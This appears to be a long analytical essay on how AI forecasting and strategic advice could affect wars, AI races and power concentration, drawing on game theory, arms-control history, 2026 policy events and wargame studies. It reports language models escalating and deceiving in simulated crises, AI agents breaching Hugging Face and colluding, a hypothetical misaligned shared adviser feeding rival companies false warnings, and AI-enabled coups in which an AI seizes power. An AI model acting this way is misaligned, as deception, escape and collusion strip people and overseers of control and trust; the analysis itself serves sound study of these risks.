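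*Hedging for Better Bets* gives a more hopeful model, in which the declining state doesn't know whether its rival's aims conflict with its own. Limited containment by the declining state reduces what a hostile rival can gain by pretending to be friendly, which makes friendly behaviour easier to believe. Such behaviour can be enough to prevent war even when the shift in power is large. Preventive war then makes sense only against a rival whose aims are known to be incompatible. If a good forecast of B's strength alarms a government, a good forecast of B's aims could therefore reassure it.

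Forecasting could also show a government the best moment to strike. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it attacks first but 0.5 if B does, and each side's costs are again 0.1. A will attack unless it holds at least 0.65, and B will attack unless A holds at most 0.6. Both would prefer a peaceful split to open war, but under any split at least one of them would gain by attacking first. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage this large has caused wars on its own. He thinks it is more likely to shrink the bargaining range, making other disagreements harder to settle.

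### Acting on suspicion

In the example of A's decline, nobody could stop B from growing stronger. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a government could choose not to make. If its rivals can see the investment clearly, the government knows they would attack before the weapons were ready, so it doesn't invest, and peace holds. If it can hide the investment, it may be tempted to build the weapons in secret, and rivals who know this may attack without conclusive evidence that it is doing so. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, adds that large, rapid shifts caused by economic growth alone are rare.

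The earlier numbers show how good a rival's intelligence has to be to deter a secret project. Suppose B can start one that will cut A's chance from 0.6 to 0.2 next year, and ignore what the project costs. Without it, B keeps 0.4 a year, worth 4.0. If A discovers the project in time, A attacks and B gets 3.0. If A misses it, B gets 0.4 this year and can claim 0.8 a year afterwards, worth 7.6. B gains by starting the project unless A's chance of catching it is above about 78%. Raising that chance from 40% to 60% would therefore not deter B and would lead to more wars, while raising it from 70% to 85% would stop B from starting the project.

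A has to decide what to do when it only suspects a project. The table shows what each choice is worth to A.

| | B has no project | B has a project |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks now | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| A waits | 6.0 | 2.4 |

A does better by attacking once it thinks the chance of a project is above about 28%. Suppose a perfectly calibrated AI forecaster, whose 30% forecasts come true 30% of the time, puts the chance at 30%. If A attacks on forecasts like this, seven in ten of its attacks will be on countries with no project. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over stockpiles of banned weapons that their own inspectors then failed to find.

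A therefore needs forecasts that are close to 0% or 100% as well as calibrated, and those depend on evidence about B that better reasoning can't supply. There may also be a limit to how well anyone can forecast war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If so, a forecaster could identify the dangerous rivalries but not which crisis would turn violent.

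### Why a government might refuse inspection

B could try to prove its innocence by letting A inspect it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why this often fails. Inspectors must see enough to be sure nobody is cheating, but what they see may also help their own government win a war. If no level of access is both thorough enough and safe enough, the two governments keep arming even though both would prefer a treaty. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the great powers' competition between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991, where the government had reason to fear that inspectors' findings would help its enemies target it.

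Suppose an inspection thorough enough to clear B would also show A where B's command posts are, raising A's chance of winning a war from 0.6 to 0.75. If the territory is then split according to the new odds, B gets 0.25 a year, worth 2.5. That is less than the 3.0 it could expect from fighting today, so B would refuse the inspection even if it were innocent, and A could not tell this refusal from a guilty one.

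Spy satellites eased this problem during the Cold War because they could count missile launchers without anyone walking through a base. In the late 1950s many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The first successful American photographic satellite flew in August 1960, and by September 1961 US intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. President Lyndon Johnson later said that the United States had been building things it didn't need because its guesses had been so far off. The arms agreements of 1972 relied on each side's own satellites to check compliance, and each government promised not to interfere with the other's.

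But the same knowledge made things more dangerous for a while. In October 1961 an American official announced that the United States was well ahead, exposing Soviet boasts about missiles as bluff. A year later the Soviet Union was putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think the exposed gap was one of Khrushchev's motives. The 1972 limits covered launchers but not warheads, which satellites couldn't count, and both countries then put more warheads on each missile.

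AI is likely to be harder to monitor from above. A large data centre is easy to photograph, and its power supply gives a rough idea of how many chips it holds. But a photograph doesn't show whether the chips are training an AI to design weapons or answering customers' emails. To find out, an inspector would need to look at the software, which is also the most valuable thing to steal.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

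Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025) describe an AI rivalry in which governments already have strong reasons to stop each other. If one country races to superintelligence and loses control of it, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it might gain what they call a "strategic monopoly" on power, perhaps by finding every hidden nuclear submarine or building a missile shield that works. They warn that rivals may be tempted to act while they still can, which is A's reasoning in the example of a sudden decline. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, which applies Fearon's theory to the same situation, also concludes that the risk of war before one state develops superintelligence is significant, mainly because of commitment problems.

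Hendrycks and colleagues think that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any government that aggressively seeks dominance in AI can expect its rivals to disrupt the project, perhaps first with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, with strikes on data centres. They argue that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because such projects are fairly easy to damage. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments tell each other clearly which steps would provoke which responses, put data centres far from cities, and make them more transparent.

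This resembles Debs and Monteiro's argument, with sabotage taking the place of war, and it depends in the same way on how well rivals can see each other's projects. Sabotage also does the attacker less harm than war, which has good and bad effects. A government that would never bomb a rival on weak evidence might still hack it. In the table above, A loses 3.6 by waiting if the project is real. If a cyberattack would reliably stop the project and A would lose only 0.36 from retaliation and damaged relations, A gains by launching it at any suspicion above 10%. Most attacks at that level of suspicion would hit innocent projects, and any of them could start a larger conflict. The builder also loses less from sabotage than from war, so it has more reason to try again.

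Openness is a problem for MAIM too. A government that reveals enough to prove that a project is harmless also shows its rival where to strike. Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that a government would agree to this openness only if its rival became just as exposed, and that it would move its most sensitive work elsewhere if it could.

Forecasts of AI progress would themselves become dangerous under such an arrangement. A government that expects a rival to reach superintelligence in six months has a reason to sabotage the rival's project now, while one that expects it to take six years has time to negotiate. Forecasters have often been badly wrong about AI, mostly by underestimating progress. A government that relied on their estimates might act too late, and one that corrected for their usual error might attack a project that was going to fail.

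### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI that would meet by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the talks are named after "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

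The incident channel addresses a problem of private information. Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a Chinese hospital's computers. Washington would know it was an accident, but Beijing wouldn't. AI agents have already breached real systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months before the summit, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

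In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. He said the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. In the same article, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and said anything involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

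Fearon's result about announcements that a government loses nothing by making applies here, because a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose would also use the channel to say it was an accident. The message is believable only if something backs it up, such as the company's records of what the agent did, or a public shutdown of the model that a guilty government wouldn't want to order. Those records could also reveal how the model works. Triolo, too, thought that how long the channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

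On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account of the meeting also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

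The agreement on human involvement would be very hard to check from outside. It also doesn't specify how much the human may rely on the machine, so an officer who approves whatever an AI recommends and one who spends a day looking for a reason to refuse both count as involved.

None of this addresses the commitment problem. Bessent said in the same interview that American AI companies needed to keep their lead, and the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips a few days before the summit. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, said America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought the modest results in September might already be near the most the relationship could bear. Combining talks with chip controls somewhat resembles the limited containment in *Hedging for Better Bets*, but China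 may see the controls as an attempt to make its decline permanent.

### Crises run by language models

The human officer's adviser may be a language model, so it matters how these models behave in a crisis. Researchers have tested this by having models play the governments.

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Every day each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no crisis. All five models tested escalated at least some of the time, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms. In the simulations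 with no initial crisis, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose to about two and a half times its starting level. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

These models are several generations old. Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, tested newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. In about 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller ones meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attack was rare. No model chose to give way or surrender, although some reduced the level of violence.

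Payne's models had the skills a strategic adviser needs. They reasoned about what the rival believed and deceived it, but this skill didn't make them restrained. Threats provoked a stronger response more often than they won a concession, and games escalated faster when each side found the other's threats believable. In Fearon's account, believable information about a rival's resolve should make a deal easier to find, but the models seem to have treated it as a reason to escalate.

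Both studies are weak evidence about real crises. The models faced no real consequences, they chose from menus that included nuclear weapons, and they may have treated the exercise as a game that somebody had to win. Payne's 21 games involved only three models, and stronger ones have come out since. The two studies' designs differ too much to show whether models have become more or less aggressive. Neither study tested an AI that advises a human leader, who could ignore its advice.

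Payne's result about deadlines bears most directly on rivalry over AI. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached. A government faces the same kind of deadline if its forecaster predicts that a rival will pull ahead for good next year.

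## Would wise advice to each competitor stop a race?

AI companies face deadlines too, because each worries that a rival may soon pull ahead. Even if every company in a race had an honest adviser with excellent judgment, the advisers might still tell them all to keep racing, depending on what each company stands to gain and lose.

### Two games

Suppose companies A and B are building the same powerful AI, and each can either race or be cautious. The first to finish gets 10 points and the other gets 2. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first and expects 6 points. If only one races, it finishes first. If one or both race, there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which each company would lose 20 points, an average loss of 2. The table gives A's expected points, then B's.

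| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Suppose companies A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If B is cautious, A gets 8 points by racing and 6 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 4 points by racing and 0 by being cautious. B faces the same payoffs, so both companies' advisers recommend racing. Each company ends up with 4 points when both could have had 6, although neither adviser has made a mistake. A better forecast of what B will do wouldn't change A's decision, because racing is A's best choice either way.

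Now suppose that a disaster would cost each company 60 points, an average loss of 6.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 6, 6 | −4, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, −4 | 0, 0 |

This is an assurance game, in which each company prefers caution if the other is cautious but would rather race than be left behind. A should now be cautious if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to be cautious. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100 points, the threshold falls to 40%.

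Good advice could therefore end a race by showing both companies that a disaster would be worse than they thought, and then giving each a reason to trust the other. The advice has to reach both companies, because if only A learns that a disaster would mean losing 60 points rather than 20, B will still race whatever A does, and A's best reply is to race as well.

The advice might also lead competitors to change the prize. Suppose a disaster takes away only 20 points, but the companies sign a binding agreement to give the winner 7 points and the loser 5. Racing alone now brings 5 points, less than the 6 from mutual caution, so the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game. The proposed deal for the United States and China to share the gains from superintelligence would work this way.

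These scores include only the companies' own losses. In a disaster, the public might lose a million points while each company loses 20. Advisers who served only their clients' interests would still recommend racing, because racing would serve those interests.

### Which game is the AI race?

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race between governments to build superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. Governments have a strong reason to race only if they think superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But an AI that could defeat every army would also be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. Rivals would have more reason to attack the project before it finished, and the few people running it could overpower their own country's institutions. Anyone who accepts this reason for racing should therefore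 expect the race to be very dangerous.

The argument doesn't settle the matter, because a government can accept all of this and still think that defeat by a rival is the likelier danger. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model that allows for either view. Two governments each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends mainly on how bad they think losing control would be, compared with the value of winning safely:

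- If they think it would be fairly bad and neither is far ahead, both race. The prisoner's dilemma falls within this case.
- If they think it would be worse, they may be in an assurance game, where a pause depends on trust.
- If they think it would be worse still, both pause without needing to trust each other.
- If one is well ahead, it may pause while the other sees a chance to overtake it and races.

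Good advice could matter a lot in the model, because governments act on how bad they believe a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues cite polls and expert statements as signs that concern is rising. Their paper is a preprint, and two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. The 15% figure is their own reading of expert surveys.

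Advice could also have the opposite effect. In the same model, governments are more willing to race when they are confident that superintelligence is possible and think the winner will take everything. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that President Trump's remark "Whoever wins AI, wins" implies the largest possible advantage for the winner. An adviser who persuaded him that second place would be tolerable might do more to bring about a pause than one who warned him of the dangers again.

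### What happens when racers learn who is ahead

The advisers considered so far know everything about the prize and the danger. In practice, much of what a company wants from an adviser is an estimate of its own strength and of how close its rivals are. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed that knowing these things can make a race more dangerous.

In their model, each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works. If it doesn't work, there is a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. "Enmity" is how much a team minds losing to a rival that succeeds. At full enmity, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

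Take two teams with full enmity, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. What they know determines how much safety they choose:

- **Neither team knows any capability, including its own.** Suppose both choose safety *s*. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01, and each extra win is worth *s*. But it also gives up 0.01 of safety in the half of races it would have won anyway, which costs 0.005. Gain and cost balance when *s* is 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 1/2.
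- **Each team knows only its own capability.** Each sets its safety at half its capability. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the risk is 2/3.
- **Each team knows both capabilities.** The weaker team gets nothing by losing, so it would cut its safety almost to zero if that would win. The stronger team can therefore afford only as much safety as its lead. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is 1/3, so the risk is again 2/3.

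In this case, all of the extra danger comes from teams learning their own strength, not their rival's. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give different results for other cases. The table shows the risk of disaster.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, capability from 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half enmity, capability from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
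| Full enmity, capability from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but AI companies can't return to it. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI developers were close to this state, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Companies now know much more, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. Learning about the rival lowers the risk when enmity is moderate. It raises the risk when enmity is full and capability counts for more, because two strong teams that would otherwise have felt safely ahead may discover that they are nearly tied. Halving enmity lowers the risk in every column, and in this model an adviser that made rivals less hostile would do more good than one that told them how their capabilities compare.

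The model assumes that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, dropped that assumption and let luck play a part. The chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

where *k* is capability minus safety, and *m* is "decisiveness", or how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and over 99% if *m* is 50.

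Emery-Xu and colleagues find that telling rivals each other's capabilities has two opposite effects. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut safety. When luck matters a lot, close rivals have less to gain by cutting corners, so the first effect is larger and open information is safer than private information. When small leads are decisive and enmity is high, open information is more dangerous. In their plotted example, the switch happens at an *m* of about 6. Not knowing one's own capability is never more dangerous than knowing it, which agrees with the table.

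They illustrate these effects with historical cases, which don't test the model. Before 1957, President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority in the American satellite programme. Then the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the United States, which turned out to be close behind, hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. The atomic bomb shows how a false belief about a rival can drive a race. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to take the German threat seriously, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. A reliable forecast of the German programme might have changed at least his advice.

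In 1939 and 1940, physicists' estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists kept publishing their results openly. As the estimates narrowed and success looked likely, governments spent far more and took greater risks. Forecasts of which research approach will work could have the same effect on AI developers, by making small leads more decisive. Research taste, which might already speed up AI progress, could also make competitors less careful.

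The leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If small leads are also decisive, the models imply that accurate news about rivals would mostly lead each company to conclude that it can't risk being careful. Safer technology may not fully solve this. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models technology races between governments, finds that competitors can respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it.

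### What AI companies did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company wants in place as its models become stronger. Anthropic had promised to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise and gave the company more room to race. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change resembles the behaviour of the stronger team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which takes only as much precaution as its lead allows.

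By September the company's chief executive was calling for a slowdown. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) linked its goal to "Pacing the Frontier", the name of an open letter from employees of leading AI companies. Amodei said two things had convinced him. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet. His plan had three steps:

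1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei said that some coordination between companies was legally difficult and would need government support. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) explains that this support would mean an exemption from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. It also notes that letting others verify what a company does is different from slowing down.

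Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. In reply, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* says neither reply fully endorsed the plan.

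Companies would give these replies in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both they prefer mutual caution to a mutual race and would welcome a rule that bound everyone. The games differ in whether a company would stay cautious once its rivals were, and no company had to show that in September. The better evidence for the hope is that Amodei changed his position after a real incident and new information about the speed of progress, which is how advice about danger is supposed to work.

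The US and Chinese governments, whose agreement mattered most, were unreceptive. Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. At the White House on 29 September, the companies signed a voluntary accord that relied on them to police themselves.

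Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. The company had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and that over 100 more employees would follow.

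In the first payoff table, a company that holds back alone loses points, so a solo delay is better evidence of willingness than a solo endorsement. But several facts make it hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up:

- Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, which UA.News says will make up for some of it.
- Part of the purpose was to stop others from stealing the model, which also protects the company's lead.
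- Outsiders can't check the original schedule or the new one, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains. The blog adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, in the documents for its stock-market listing.
- Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning, though index funds had to buy them the same day for unrelated reasons.

That day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. But Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

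Critics disagreed about what stood in the way of slowing the race. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb its fixed costs and small ones can't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the industry shouldn't regulate itself, and that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. An adviser to a smaller rival might reasonably warn that a limit on pace would preserve Anthropic's lead. Anthropic hopes to lead a "race to the top" in which others copy its safety practices, but Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that staying at the front also pushes others to race towards superintelligence.

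The sharpest strategic disagreement was about China. Amodei thinks that stopping development is neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), replying for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. That plan makes sense if China might be playing an assurance game, though the United States would give up some of its lead to find out.

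An AI adviser could have told these leaders little about the danger that they didn't already know, but it might have helped with the practical obstacles, for example by drafting rules that small companies could afford to follow.

### Tools for striking and keeping agreements

In a prisoner's dilemma, a good adviser would recommend racing but also look for ways to change the game, such as making cheating easier to catch. Suppose, in the first table, that B promises to be cautious but will start racing if it catches A racing soon enough to draw level. A then gets 8 points if it races and B doesn't catch it in time, 4 if B does, and 6 if it is cautious. Caution gives A more points on average if B's chance of catching it in time is above 50%.

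AI could help with each part of such an agreement. Dafoe and colleagues' *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) divides the skills of cooperation into understanding other parties, communicating with them, making believable commitments and building institutions. An AI negotiator could search thousands of possible deals for one that both companies prefer to racing. An AI inspector could read a company's training code, report only whether the company had kept its promise, and delete everything it had seen. Human inspectors can't forget what they learn, which is one reason governments refuse them. But each company would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspector and that the other company had shown it all of its code.

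They would also need something to inspect. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. The New Indian Express notes that outsiders also can't see how fast an AI is improving itself.

Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published how much the perplexity of its models had improved during the first stage of training, asked other companies to do the same, and suggested using the figure to set the pace of AI development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A company could respect a limit on perplexity and still make its model much more capable in later training. Published figures would also show rivals how close they are to each other, which is dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model unless the figures come with an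 enforceable limit.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model an agreement that needs no outside enforcer. The laggard gives up one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares some of its other discoveries. Each side keeps the bargain because it would lose by breaking it. When the rewards for being first are high, though, this works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. AI advisers could help rivals recognise when they are in that range and work out which discoveries are safe to share.

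The same tools could help people cooperate against everyone else. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and the suspects do best as a pair if neither confesses. If they are guilty, the public loses when they cooperate. Two AI companies with a good negotiating tool could agree to test every new model for 60 days, or to keep quiet about accidents and raise their prices together. Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists collusion as one of three main ways groups of AI systems can go wrong, alongside conflict and failure to coordinate. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that skill at understanding others and making commitments can be used for deception and threats. Forethought, which has sketched AI tools for negotiating and for confidentially checking compliance, worries that small groups could use them to conspire.

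Antitrust law exists partly because agreements between competitors often harm customers. A general exemption for AI companies would make it easier for them to agree to slow down, but it would also remove that protection. A narrower exemption could cover only agreements whose terms the companies publish and that a regulator can cancel. Companies could still make harmful deals in private, but small companies and the public could object to the published terms.

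AI agents may also collude without anyone asking them to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so, and Amodei says some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. So while training AI to cooperate better could help rival companies keep a promise to each other, it could also help their AI systems evade both companies.

### If everyone asks the same adviser

Rivals might get much of the benefit of a negotiated agreement by consulting the same model. In the assurance game, a company hesitates because it doesn't know what the other will do. If one trusted adviser publicly recommends caution to both, each has good reason to comply, because each expects the other to comply and prefers caution when the other is cautious. If a disaster means losing 60 points, this works as long as each thinks the other is more than two thirds likely to comply.

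Wise advice to each competitor doesn't stop a race in the prisoner's dilemma. A company that expects its rival to follow advice to be cautious can expect 8 points for racing and 6 for following the advice too. One reply is that companies relying on the same model will tend to make the same choice, so each should compare 6 points for mutual caution with 4 for a mutual race. That holds only if the companies let the model decide. If executives read the advice and decide for themselves, each company can still get 8 points by racing when its rival is cautious.

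A shared adviser would also repeat its mistakes to every competitor. If five companies were considering the same risky training method and shared an adviser with a 10% chance of missing the danger, there would be a 10% chance that none of them was warned.

| | Five independent advisers | One shared adviser |
|---|---|---|
| At least one company misses the danger | 41% | 10% |
| All five companies miss it | 0.001% | 10% |

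If one careless company can cause a disaster for everyone, the shared adviser cuts the risk from 41% to 10%. If a company that notices the danger would warn the others, and they would listen, independent advisers are far safer. AI races probably include both kinds of danger. A company that spots a flaw in a common training method can publish it, but a company with a profitable shortcut may ignore warnings.

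If the shared model is misaligned, the copies advising different companies could work together. One copy might tell company A that company B is about to race, while another tells B the same about A. Each company would then speed up, which would seem to confirm the warning its rival had received. A misaligned model could also do harm by recommending caution to everyone, if the delay gave it time to carry out its own plans.

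The leading AI companies are unlikely to rely on the same AI adviser. OpenAI has little reason to ask Anthropic's Claude whether to slow down, and the American and Chinese governments have even less reason to trust each other's models. Smaller companies and governments are more likely to share an adviser, because they mostly buy from the same few developers. They could reduce the risk of a shared mistake by also consulting another developer's model, although models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes.

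## What if only a few people have the best strategic adviser?

When rivals have advisers of similar quality, each rival has some chance of seeing through the others' plans. If one rival has a far better adviser and keeps it private, the others' chance shrinks. The danger then is power concentration, in which a small group gains lasting control that others cannot check.

### From good advice to lasting control

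Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a very small group, perhaps one person, could use advanced AI to seize power illegally, even in an established democracy. Leaders might replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only them, or developers might build AI that is secretly loyal to them. An exclusive adviser matters most in another scenario, where only a few people inside an AI project or a government can use AI with superhuman skill at strategic planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They use it to build power until they can stage a coup. Automated AI research could lead to this by putting one project far ahead and leaving it with few human staff who need access to the newest model.

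Suppose a prime minister alone has such an adviser and wants to stay in office for good. Her advantage could grow like this:

1. She predicts her rivals better than they predict her. The adviser identifies the coalition partner that would trade its support for a ministry, and the general who would object to her plans.
2. She chooses better moments and better arguments. She proposes an emergency law in the week after a flood, when opposing it looks callous, and has a separate case ready for each faction.
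3. She reinvests what she wins. The law lets her award contracts without competition, and she uses the money and favours to secure more computing power and a newer model. Her opponents' advisers fall further behind.
4. She needs fewer people who might refuse. Analysts, lawyers and speechwriters no longer have to know the plan, so none of them can resign or ring a newspaper.

People have stopped coups before by refusing orders. When hardliners in the Soviet government tried to take over in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

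An adviser could weaken this check, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose a plot needs 50 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that all 50 go along is about 8%. If 30 of them are planners whom the adviser can replace, the chance that the other 20 all go along is 36%. If the adviser also helps to pick recruits who have only a 2% chance of refusing, it rises to 67%. The remaining 20 carry guns, block roads and run the television station. Replacing them takes armed drones or automated ministries, which is why Davidson and colleagues worry so much about AI that obeys a single leader.

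Plotters who use AI to seize power also put themselves at risk. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that they have to trust the AI, with few people left to keep it under control, so a misaligned system could easily take the power for itself.

### How far the advantage could go

Bostrom calls the extreme outcome a "decisive strategic advantage", a position strong enough for its holder to dominate the whole world. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this depends on the competition, so a weapon that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the holder has to be safe from every existing or future attack. Seizing one country therefore falls well short of a decisive strategic advantage, unless that country is far ahead of all the others.

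The United States came closest to such a position between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had atomic weapons. The few bombs it had at first probably wouldn't have been enough, since the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and army. The United States didn't try, and instead proposed international control of atomic energy. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan failed when Stalin saw that America's allies could outvote him.

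Bostrom thinks people hold back partly because they are reluctant to bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, and that many such restraints would not apply to an AI. A ruler with an AI adviser is somewhere in between. She still has a lot to lose, but she might accept a gamble she would refuse at a 50% chance of success if a trusted adviser put the chance at 95%, even if the adviser was wrong.

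Forethought describes a milder form, "epistemic power concentration". Whoever has the best tools for working out what is true uses them to get better financial or political results, which helps them keep the best tools. This can happen without anyone breaking a law. In an 80,000 Hours interview, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar imagines an America where elections continue and the candidate offering the nicest material benefits wins, while a handful of very rich people decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. Her interviewer, Qureshi, reports that Hadshar thinks gradual changes like this could be as dangerous as coups.

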